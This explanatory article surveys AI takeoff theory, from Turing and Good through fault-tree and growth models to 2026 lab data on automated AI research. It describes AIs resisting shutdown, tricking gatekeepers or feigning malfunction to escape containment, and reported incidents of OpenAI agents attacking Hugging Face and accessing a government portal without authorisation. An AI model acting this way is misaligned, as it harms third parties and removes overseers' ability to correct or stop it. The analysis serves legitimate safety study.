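# Takeoff scenarios for self-improving AI, and whether human intervention and shutdown can limit them

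## What is an AI takeoff, and what would it mean for people to stop one?

An AI takeoff is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. Most writers assume it would happen through recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next. People may take part in every cycle or in none. Researchers disagree about whether a takeoff will happen, how long it would last and where it would end. They also disagree about whether the people who started one could stop it, a question older than the term "takeoff".

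### Two early texts

On 15 May 1951, BBC radio broadcast the mathematician Alan Turing's *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), the third of five talks by British computing pioneers. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes how much it differed from the others. Douglas Hartree, who opened the series, had told listeners that a computer carries out its instructions blindly. Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, but he denied that people must know what their orders will lead to, just as someone can plant a seed without understanding germination.

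Near the end, Turing discussed why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. It might think more intelligently than its makers, and even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He mentioned turning off the power only as part of this concession and did not argue that it would work. He thought the danger was somewhat distant, but that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes a blunter text of his from the same year, in which he expected the machines to take control at some stage.

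The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The premises don't justify "unquestionably", because a machine that can design a better one may still need a long time to do it. If each improvement is also smaller and harder to find than the last, progress will slow down instead of accelerating.

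Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is strange because people would have to ask the machine how to control it, whereas Turing's switch was in human hands. A machine that isn't docile could give a false answer, and one that answered honestly would already be mostly safe. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool at all.

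### Models, agents and ways to intervene

Turing's machine filled a room in Manchester, and cutting its power was enough to disable it. A present-day AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. These are set in a training run, in which the developer gives the model many examples or tasks and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the results. The calculation this requires is called compute, and a large run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a file, and anyone who has it and enough chips can run the model, in as many copies as the chips allow. Cutting the power to those chips stops the copies but leaves the file intact.

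An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Theorists usually describe the objective with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose a robot's utility function assigns 10 to delivering coffee and 0 to any other outcome. If the robot has a 0.7 probability of delivering the coffee by the short corridor and 0.9 by the long one, the expected utilities are 7 and 9, so it takes the long corridor. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses these tools to study shutdown, because a robot can't deliver coffee once it is switched off and so may have a reason to disable its off switch.

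*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) defines a superintelligence as an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The system that begins the takeoff, called a seed AI, can be much narrower. One candidate, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a system that is worse than humans at most things but especially good at coding and AI research. Each new or modified system that an AI builds or helps to build is its successor.

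People could intervene in such a loop in four ways, which public argument tends to run together.

- Not starting: nobody carries out the training run, or hands over the research work, from which the loop would begin.
- Slowing: the loop goes on, but each trip round it (the generation time) takes longer, for instance because a rule caps compute or demands tests before the next successor.
- Pausing: training or use stops for a while, the developer keeps the weights, and work may resume.
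- Shutting down: the operation of the system ends, including any copies and helper systems it has started. The off switch is whatever technical and legal means people have for bringing this about.

Turing's "strategic moments" sound more like pauses than a shutdown, since power turned off at particular moments would presumably be turned back on. The four interventions also face different obstacles. Not starting involves no AI that could resist, but everyone able to start has to refrain. One developer can carry out a shutdown if no one else has the system, but the shutdown has to work despite whatever the AI can do by then. Slowing alone doesn't stop a takeoff, but it gives people time to decide on something stronger.

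### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum used a fault tree, a method engineers apply to nuclear power plants, to model how a superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe. A fault tree puts an unwanted event at the top and the events and conditions that could cause it below, joined by logic gates. An AND gate requires everything beneath it to happen, while an OR gate requires only one item. In this tree, the catastrophe occurs if the superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough superiority to achieve complete world domination, and then acts unsafely. Below these two events are six conditions, all of which must hold for the catastrophe to occur.

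1. Superintelligence by way of a takeoff is possible. Some writers doubt that people could ever create even human-level AI.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so that nothing keeps the AI from gaining its decisive advantage.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe. A few authors expect sufficiently intelligent minds to become cooperative unprompted; Steve Omohundro, on the other side, argues that even the goal of playing chess well could lead an AI to hoard the world's resources.
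6. Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely. Bostrom holds that nothing could, once it has the advantage.

The diagram is encouraging in one way, since preventing any single condition prevents the catastrophe. But it gives no probabilities. Barrett and Baum use only true and false as values because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate. Requiring six conditions makes the catastrophe unlikely only if they are fairly independent, which seems doubtful because an AI whose goals have turned out unsafe is also the AI most likely to work against its containment.

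Stopping a takeoff belongs under the third condition. Barrett and Baum divide containment into takeoff limits, which restrict an AI's ability to improve itself recursively, and measures that contain a superintelligence once it exists. They combine the two inconsistently. In one sentence, containment fails if either the takeoff limits or the later measures fail. In the next, the AI gains its advantage if it takes off and nobody contains it. If each line of defence independently had an even chance of failing, containment would fail three times in four under the first reading and once in four under the second. The second reading fits their own definition better, because a securely confined superintelligence has no decisive advantage, even if the takeoff limits failed.

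The branch for takeoff limits splits again, into hard and soft takeoff, and this time "or" is right because limits that work for only one kind leave the other open. Barrett and Baum list the same three routes under each kind: more hardware, faster hardware and smarter software. Any of the six resulting paths is enough for the limits to fail, so a government that controls the supply of chips but ignores software research leaves a path open to both hard and soft takeoff. Barrett and Baum express doubt about one path, the gradual gain of more hardware. An AI able to acquire more machines than its designers intended could perhaps acquire most of the world's at once, which would make the takeoff a hard one.

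The model includes five interventions: review boards for risky projects, safety research, the enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and enforcement by other AIs. A review board that blocks a project keeps a takeoff from starting. The list does not include an off switch, but someone who uses one during a takeoff is imposing a takeoff limit by hand, which is possible only in a soft takeoff.

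### Hard by definition

Barrett and Baum define a hard takeoff as one that "proceeds rapidly, with no opportunity for human intervention", while a soft takeoff is slow enough to permit a significant amount of intervention. The claim that nobody can stop a hard takeoff is therefore true by definition and provides no information about AI. Which kind would occur is an open question, and anyone who expects people to be unable to intervene needs to argue from evidence about speeds, warning signs and institutions.

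Under other definitions, the same words make a claim that could be false. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which collects competing definitions, reports that Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A takeoff lasting a few days would be fast, but people could perhaps stop it if they had built an automatic cut-off beforehand. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This measures how abruptly the world changes, so a takeoff that counts as slow might still give people no chance to intervene at the laboratory where it began.

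Defining soft and hard takeoffs by how much room people have to intervene suits the question of shutdown. That room depends on both the speed of the takeoff and the response lag, which is the time from the start of a problem until people have noticed it, decided what to do and carried it out. A six-week takeoff could be soft for a developer with a rehearsed plan but hard for one that has to wait for a quarterly board meeting. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a case at the slow extreme, in which some people remain smarter than the AIs for fifty years and can test and retest the AIs' programming, which would give almost any institution time to respond.

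Barrett and Baum's tree includes limits on a hard takeoff. These make sense if people install them in advance, since the definition only rules out intervening once the takeoff is under way. Barrett and Baum also cite a suggestion from two earlier papers that a seed AI created sooner would be more likely to take off softly, because it would have slower hardware and more primitive programming tools. If this is right, the kind of takeoff depends partly on when people choose to begin, though beginning sooner would leave them less time to design a safe AI.

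### Two senses of "bounded"

Growth in AI capabilities might level off by itself, because further improvements become too hard to find or because chips and electricity run short, or people might stop it. Writers call a takeoff bounded in either case, but the two are not equally reassuring. A natural limit holds without anyone enforcing it, but people can't choose where it falls, and a limit far beyond human ability would not protect anyone while AI was advancing toward it. People who stop a takeoff can in principle choose the level at which it stops, but they have to keep enforcing that choice. An unbounded takeoff is one that people cannot stop, although physical limits would still apply at some point.

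The two can work together. A plateau that lasts a year before someone finds a way past it doesn't limit AI permanently, but it gives people a year to act.

### What a successful shutdown requires

Barrett and Baum's tree favours the defender, who needs to break only one of its six conditions. A shutdown in the middle of a takeoff reverses this advantage, because five things must all go right. If each had a 90 per cent chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the shutdown would succeed about 59 per cent of the time.

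To stop a takeoff, people must notice it while they can still intervene. They must then decide to act, probably on ambiguous evidence, and probably in a company that would lose money and competitive position by stopping over a false alarm.

The AI must also not prevent the shutdown. An AI that cooperates when its developers correct it or shut it down is called corrigible. One that isn't corrigible could manipulate people as well as block the off switch. Barrett and Baum cite Bostrom's examples of an AI that tricks or persuades its gatekeepers, or pretends to malfunction so that they temporarily lift its containment. An AI could use the same methods to keep people from noticing a problem or agreeing on what to do.

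Next, the switch must reach every copy of the AI. Its weights are stored in a file, which may exist in several places by the time anyone acts. Successors and helper programs may also be running on machines the developer does not own.

Stopping a takeoff also means that growth does not resume afterward. A shutdown merely delays the takeoff if the developer restarts from the saved weights a month later with nothing changed, or if a competitor with similar methods and chips is a few months behind.

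## How fast could self-improvement go, and would it level off by itself?

How long people would have for a shutdown depends on how quickly capability grows once AI does much of the research on AI. Economists and computer scientists usually start from one short equation. Let A be the capability of the best AI system on some agreed scale, and suppose that the speed at which A rises depends only on A:

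dA/dt = k × A^r

The constant k scales the rate of improvement. The exponent r determines how much a gain in capability A speeds up later gains. Doubling A doubles the rate of improvement if r = 1, less than doubles it if r is lower, and more than doubles it if r is higher.

Dividing both sides by A^r and integrating, from a starting value of A = 1, gives

A^(1 − r) = 1 + (1 − r) × k × t

for every r except 1, where the solution is the ordinary exponential A = e^(kt). With k = 0.7 a year, the exponential doubles about once a year. The columns below differ only in r.

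| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 5 years | 14 | 33 | 412 |
| 7 years | 30 | 134 | about 312 million |
| 7.14 years | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

At r = 0.8, the right-hand side of the solution reaches 2 after 7.14 years, so A is 2^5, or 32. At r = 1.2, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.14t, so A is 1/(1 − 0.14t)^5. As the right-hand side falls to zero, A grows past every finite number, which mathematicians call a singularity.

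Someone measuring capability in the second year, with an error of 25% either way, could hardly tell the three curves apart. In the column for r = 0.8, growth slows in percentage terms but never levels off, and no other value of r produces a plateau either. If a takeoff does level off, the cause must be something this equation leaves out.

### Where the exponent comes from

Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), traces the recent models back to the economist Charles I. Jones, who in 1995 described the growth of technology as

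dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential.

If AI systems do the research, and A now measures how efficiently they use compute, a fixed stock of chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to A. Replacing L with A makes the right-hand side a constant times A^(1 + λ − β), so r = 1 + λ − β. This exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which means the additional researchers more than make up for ideas becoming scarcer.

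Ord points out that this is a model of a growing workforce whose members never get smarter. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these two effects. Better technology gets more research out of each chip, and it shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks in that model complement one another, so abundant AI labour on most of them is of limited use while the rest still need humans.

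### Estimates of the return on research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) tried to find out whether progress would speed up or slow down once AI does AI research. They give the example of an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, it takes three-quarters as long, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

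For real research, the return is the number of times software doubles when the cumulative effort spent on it doubles. This number is also called r, although it is not the exponent in the growth equation. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the return is 1/β and the exponent is 2 − β, so a return of 1.4 corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3. Both are above 1 when β is below 1.

The evidence comes mainly from Epoch, a research group that compared gains in algorithms with the growing number of researchers. For image recognition, its median estimate of the return was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson adjust these estimates upward, perhaps by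 a factor of two for techniques applied after the main training run and another factor of two for gains in capability that efficiency figures don't measure. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4.

Those adjustments rest on much less evidence than the figure for image recognition does. All this progress also took place while researchers had more compute every year. To account for a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson lower their range to roughly 0.5 to 2, which includes values above and below the threshold. They put the probability of a software-only explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming that AI has fully automated the research, hardware stays constant and people don't intervene.

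Software could improve quickly in the first year even with a return below 1. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With a return of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. With a return of 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Improvement comes in steps

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately sped up the next. In practice, a developer designs a model, trains it, often for months, and only then uses it to work on a successor. Ord argues that this makes a vertical growth curve much harder to reach.

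Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth trip round the loop, and ΔAₙ the capability gained on that trip. If Tₙ is the same for every trip, only finitely many trips fit in before any given date. Each ΔAₙ is finite, so A is finite on every date, however large the gains become. This is also true if generation times shrink but never fall below some minimum above zero. For example, if each trip adds A², A grows as an exponential of an exponential, whereas the continuous equation with the same growth term would make A infinite at a finite time.

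Ord's singularity theorem states exactly what a vertical curve requires:

A(t) has a singularity if and only if ΣTₙ converges and ΣΔAₙ diverges to infinity.

A passes every finite level before a definite date if and only if the generation times of infinitely many trips add up to a finite total and the gains add up to more than any limit. If the generation times have no finite total, A has made only finitely many gains by any date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays under a ceiling even after infinitely many trips.

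A loop can have a singularity even if its gains don't grow. In one of Ord's examples, the nth trip around the loop takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A, but A still becomes infinite in a finite time. Another example has no singularity even though the nth trip multiplies A by 2^A, because each trip takes 1/n units of time and the total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit.

But the second loop may be no safer than the first, even though it has no singularity. If the unit is a year and A starts at 1, the loop with the singularity takes A to between 11 and 12 in ten years and needs about a century to become vertical. In the loop without one, A has more than 600 digits shortly after the second year. The theorem establishes whether a curve ever becomes vertical, but someone waiting to intervene needs to know how high it will be next month. Ord warns that merely speeding up human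 research tenfold, without changing the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Solomonoff's example, with a floor

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both of Ord's conditions. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then works twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4, speed becomes infinite at year 4.

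Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because it takes at least that long to make the new chips and put them to use. The first four doublings go as before and end after three years and nine months. The fifth takes three months instead of six weeks, so at year 4 speed is 32 times its starting value instead of infinite. From then on, speed doubles four times a year, which multiplies it by 16 each year. It reaches 512 times its starting value at year 5 and more than 500 million times at year 10.

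So the floor removes the singularity and still leaves very little time to react.

In this example each generation brings one doubling, so generation time and doubling time are the same, but usually they differ. If a developer releases one model a year and the improvement factor grows with each release, the doubling time can shrink toward zero while the generation time stays at a year. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

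Some self-improvement loops take only seconds, such as a model rewriting its own scaffold, the program around it that supplies tools and instructions. But this changes only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Designing a better main training run takes months, and replacing the most advanced machinery for printing chips could take decades.

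Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening the training runs. A developer whose methods became 30 times more efficient could use a factor of 3 to shorten runs and the remaining factor of 10 to train larger models. If the first run takes two months and each run takes 90 per cent as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. These run times satisfy Ord's condition on generation times, but only if the 10 per cent reductions continue forever. A dozen reductions would shorten a two-month run to about 17 days, which would matter even if no further reduction were possible.

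### From faster growth to a plateau

Ord combines the floor and a ceiling to describe a takeoff in four phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall toward machine speed and growth is faster than exponential. Once generation times can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper than before. Finally, it slows toward a plateau. This sequence assumes that each round of self-improvement multiplies A by about the same factor until the ceiling is near.

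Ord lists several ceilings, from the most remote to the nearest:

- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn some things, and could not predict every chaotic system.
- Intelligence per unit of resources. The solar system has one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- The kind of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
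- The kind of algorithm. The best possible neural network may not make the best use of its compute.
- Training data, which contain little on skills that people don't put into words.
- The starting system, whose own defects may stall the ascent before any of the other limits comes into play.

The last three could in principle stop a takeoff near human level. Any discussion of takeoff that treats the result as perfectly rational and all-knowing implicitly assumes the case at the top of the list.

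The shape of the curve also depends on what A measures. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Ord observes that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, and that a system with one might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. A curve that becomes vertical when A is the time horizon can therefore correspond to a score of 100 per cent when A is the test score.

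### Would compute for experiments run short?

No one can know whether an idea for a better training method works until it is tested, and testing takes chips. If more thinking can't make up for a shortage of tests, millions of AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) frame the question in terms of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. When σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and the condition for an explosion is the one derived above, λ greater than β. When σ is below 1, even unlimited labour on a fixed stock of chips yields only a limited research effort. Growth could then explode only if ideas became so much easier to find as algorithms improved that a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu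 find that fairly implausible.

They estimated σ, which measures how well compute and researchers' labour substitute for each other, from the hiring and computing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so the size of the firms' shift toward compute indicates how well it replaces labour. The estimate was 2.58, which means the two are good substitutes. They then replaced raw compute in the analysis with the number of experiments the firms could run near the size of the largest models at the time. Each such experiment became more expensive as those models grew, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which researchers' labour cannot replace experiments at all.

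Both estimates rest on 27 observations from four firms, so neither deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each firm spent on research, so they assumed it was one third of the firm's training compute every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The comparison does show that the disagreement is about whether an experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model for researchers to learn anything from it.

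Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to get around the compute shortage. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. AI researchers could plan experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result is clear. They could also extrapolate from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

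More efficient algorithms get around the compute limit only if small experiments are enough. Whitfill and Wu note that a better algorithm makes research compute and training compute go further by the same proportion, so the number of full-sized experiments a firm can run stays the same. Extrapolating from small experiments is more promising, but a fixed thousandfold reduction in the compute needed would speed up research without removing the limit. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to remove it. Eth and Davidson concede that researchers may learn little from tests on small models once the best systems are much larger.

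A developer could also buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a second, economic loop, in which higher output pays for further research. That loop relieves the shortage, though presumably no faster than people and machines can build chip factories and power stations.

### Hardware, data and physical tests

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) replies to Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff. Bostrom defines the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it divided by its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall asks what happens if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, as it might once a system has found the easy improvements. The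 two increases then cancel out, and intelligence grows by about the same amount each year (r = 0 in the growth equation).

To show that recalcitrance might rise, Benthall considers prediction, which he takes to be part of any intelligence. A system that predicts by updating probabilities on evidence might improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently improve the beliefs it held before seeing any evidence, because that would take evidence. It can also gather better data, but only by interacting with the outside world. Benthall concludes that self-improvement by software alone soon runs into limits, though he doesn't call the argument decisive.

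Benthall's argument shows that limits exist, but not where they are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, on its basic training objective by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Benthall's hardware limit would eventually end gains of this kind, but it had not done so by then. Eth and Davidson add that the largest training runs already used close to 100 times the computation they attribute to a human brain over 30 years of growing up and learning, so there may be a lot of waste left to remove. Both observations concern speed and efficiency. Benthall's point about data is harder to answer, although Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that most progress in algorithms helps models get more out of the data they already have.

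Physical experiments are the slowest way to get new data. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that they set a minimum time for discovery that more intelligence cannot shorten. In the paper's simulation, an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. Intelligence is the probability that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one, and each test takes the same time for every agent. An agent with a probability of 0.9 can therefore be at most nine times as fast as one with 0.1. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 units when each test took one.

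Much of this follows from the set-up. Luuk's agents can't invent a quicker test, run a hundred tests side by side or learn more from each result, though one would expect a brilliant experimenter to do all three. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes more flexibility. It treats research effort as a blend of thinking and physical work, and sets the share of thinking at about 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of research spending. On that formula, a thousand times as much thinking with the same laboratories raises research effort about 126-fold. The result assumes that thinking can always replace some physical work, which is again the question about σ.

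Luuk accepts that his argument is weaker for purely digital fields, and the software part of the self-improvement loop is almost entirely digital. The need for physical tests would slow an AI developing better chips or new materials much more than one rewriting training code.

### Where the loop stood in September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would already speed up by itself, with no growth in the human workforce or in training compute. They add two effects of better algorithms: these make the next algorithms easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable models, which find new algorithms faster. They measure each effect as the percentage change that follows from a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms. If the sum is above 1, growth accelerates by itself. The sum is the value of r in the growth equation at one moment.

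They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. By their calculation, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimated the actual figure at around 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. Over ten points, a 9 per cent gain per point multiplies productivity by about 2.4, while the threshold requires about 4.

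By this estimate the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough. They think the return has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Even crossing the threshold would not prove that an explosion had begun. The return could fall again if human judgement, data or compute for experiments ran short, and Ord shows that measuring a limited stretch of growth cannot establish how the curve will continue.

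AI companies could measure and publish data that would sharpen the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the laboratories, how the companies divide their research budgets between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

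## Where can people still step in, and how long would they have?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people still choose the aims of research and decide whether to train and release the next model. AI does a growing share of the work between those decisions. Nearly all the figures on this come from the companies, which know their own work best but also want to sell models and persuade regulators.

### Who decides at each point of the loop

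According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), people set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system. The company's usage data are weak evidence for this. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its coding agents wrote, but a plan takes few words, so the fraction would be small even if researchers took many of their ideas from the agents.

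Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes a more direct test of research judgement. Staff picked 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude, the company's model, had taken an unproductive turn. They showed several versions of Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each answer was better than what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 was judged better in 51 per cent of cases, and the best of April 2026 in 64 per cent. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. They could give a useful second opinion to someone who had gone wrong, but that ability falls far short of choosing what a laboratory should work on.

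By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Engineers can still reject a change, but they have to read it first, and human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's public website. A model that reviews code written by another version of itself may miss the same bugs.

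In experiments, people usually set the goal and AI looks for a way to reach it. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were putting in 3.1 working days for every day of human labour. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Each intervention is a chance for a researcher to notice a problem, so there will be fewer of these chances as agents improve.

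Whoever allocates compute can slow the loop without understanding what any particular agent is doing. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices the company charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Allocation also determines how much checking gets done. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic gave about 6 per cent of its compute for AI research and development to safety work during one week in July.

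Senior staff decide whether to start a training run, whether to act on test results and whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A model that tests as "High" in a dangerous capability cannot be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", the company must also have safeguards in place during development, so a test result can interrupt training as well as release. Everyone in this chain is part of OpenAI, which also writes the framework.

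### What "leads" means in Anthropic's 26 per cent

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means AL4 on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found no AL5 work in any area it measured.

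For 26 per cent of Anthropic's research, a person still writes the prompt and watches, but no longer directs each step. The figure doesn't mean that Claude chooses that research. The estimate comes from internal records such as chat messages, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that its own models did the rating.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, draws on internal data and interviews with staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and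 adds that METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

Readers can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

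### How much capability grows while people respond

The response lag is the sum of three delays, in noticing, deciding and carrying out. If capability doubles every D days, a lag of L days multiplies it by

2^(L/D)

| Response lag | Doubling every 120 days | Doubling every 30 days | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0002 | 1.001 | 1.01 |
| 9 days | 1.05 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 44 days | 1.3 | 2.8 | about 26,000 |

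Anthropic describes the recent trend in METR's time horizon as a doubling roughly every four months, or about 120 days. At this 2026 pace, an institution that takes nine days to respond will face almost the same AI at the end as at the start. If capability instead doubled every three days, a hypothetical figure for the middle of a takeoff, the AI would be eight times as capable by the end, and a plan made on the first day might no longer work.

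The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant during the lag, so it underestimates growth in a takeoff that speeds up. In Eth and Davidson's example with a return of 3, software efficiency doubles four times in 44 days, with the first doubling taking 19 days. That multiplies efficiency by 16, whereas a constant 19-day doubling time would multiply it by 5 over the same 44 days.

The formula also does not measure what an AI does in the meantime. A large group of agents can cause a great deal of damage in nine days without becoming more capable.

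### Noticing took longest

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI says that on the same day it shut down the service its training environments ran on. Almost all of the nine days between the start of the attack and the shutdown were therefore spent finding out whose agents were responsible. Once OpenAI knew, it decided on this first step and carried it out in less than a day.

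Another incident took longer to detect. In August, OpenAI learned of access to an Australian government portal on 18 June, at least 44 days earlier. These delays cover only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

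One reason is that OpenAI wasn't monitoring everything. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that monitoring had focused on the work the company considered riskiest and left out some training runs and other uses of models with tools. For models above a certain capability, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Automatic detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much compute as the activity it covers.

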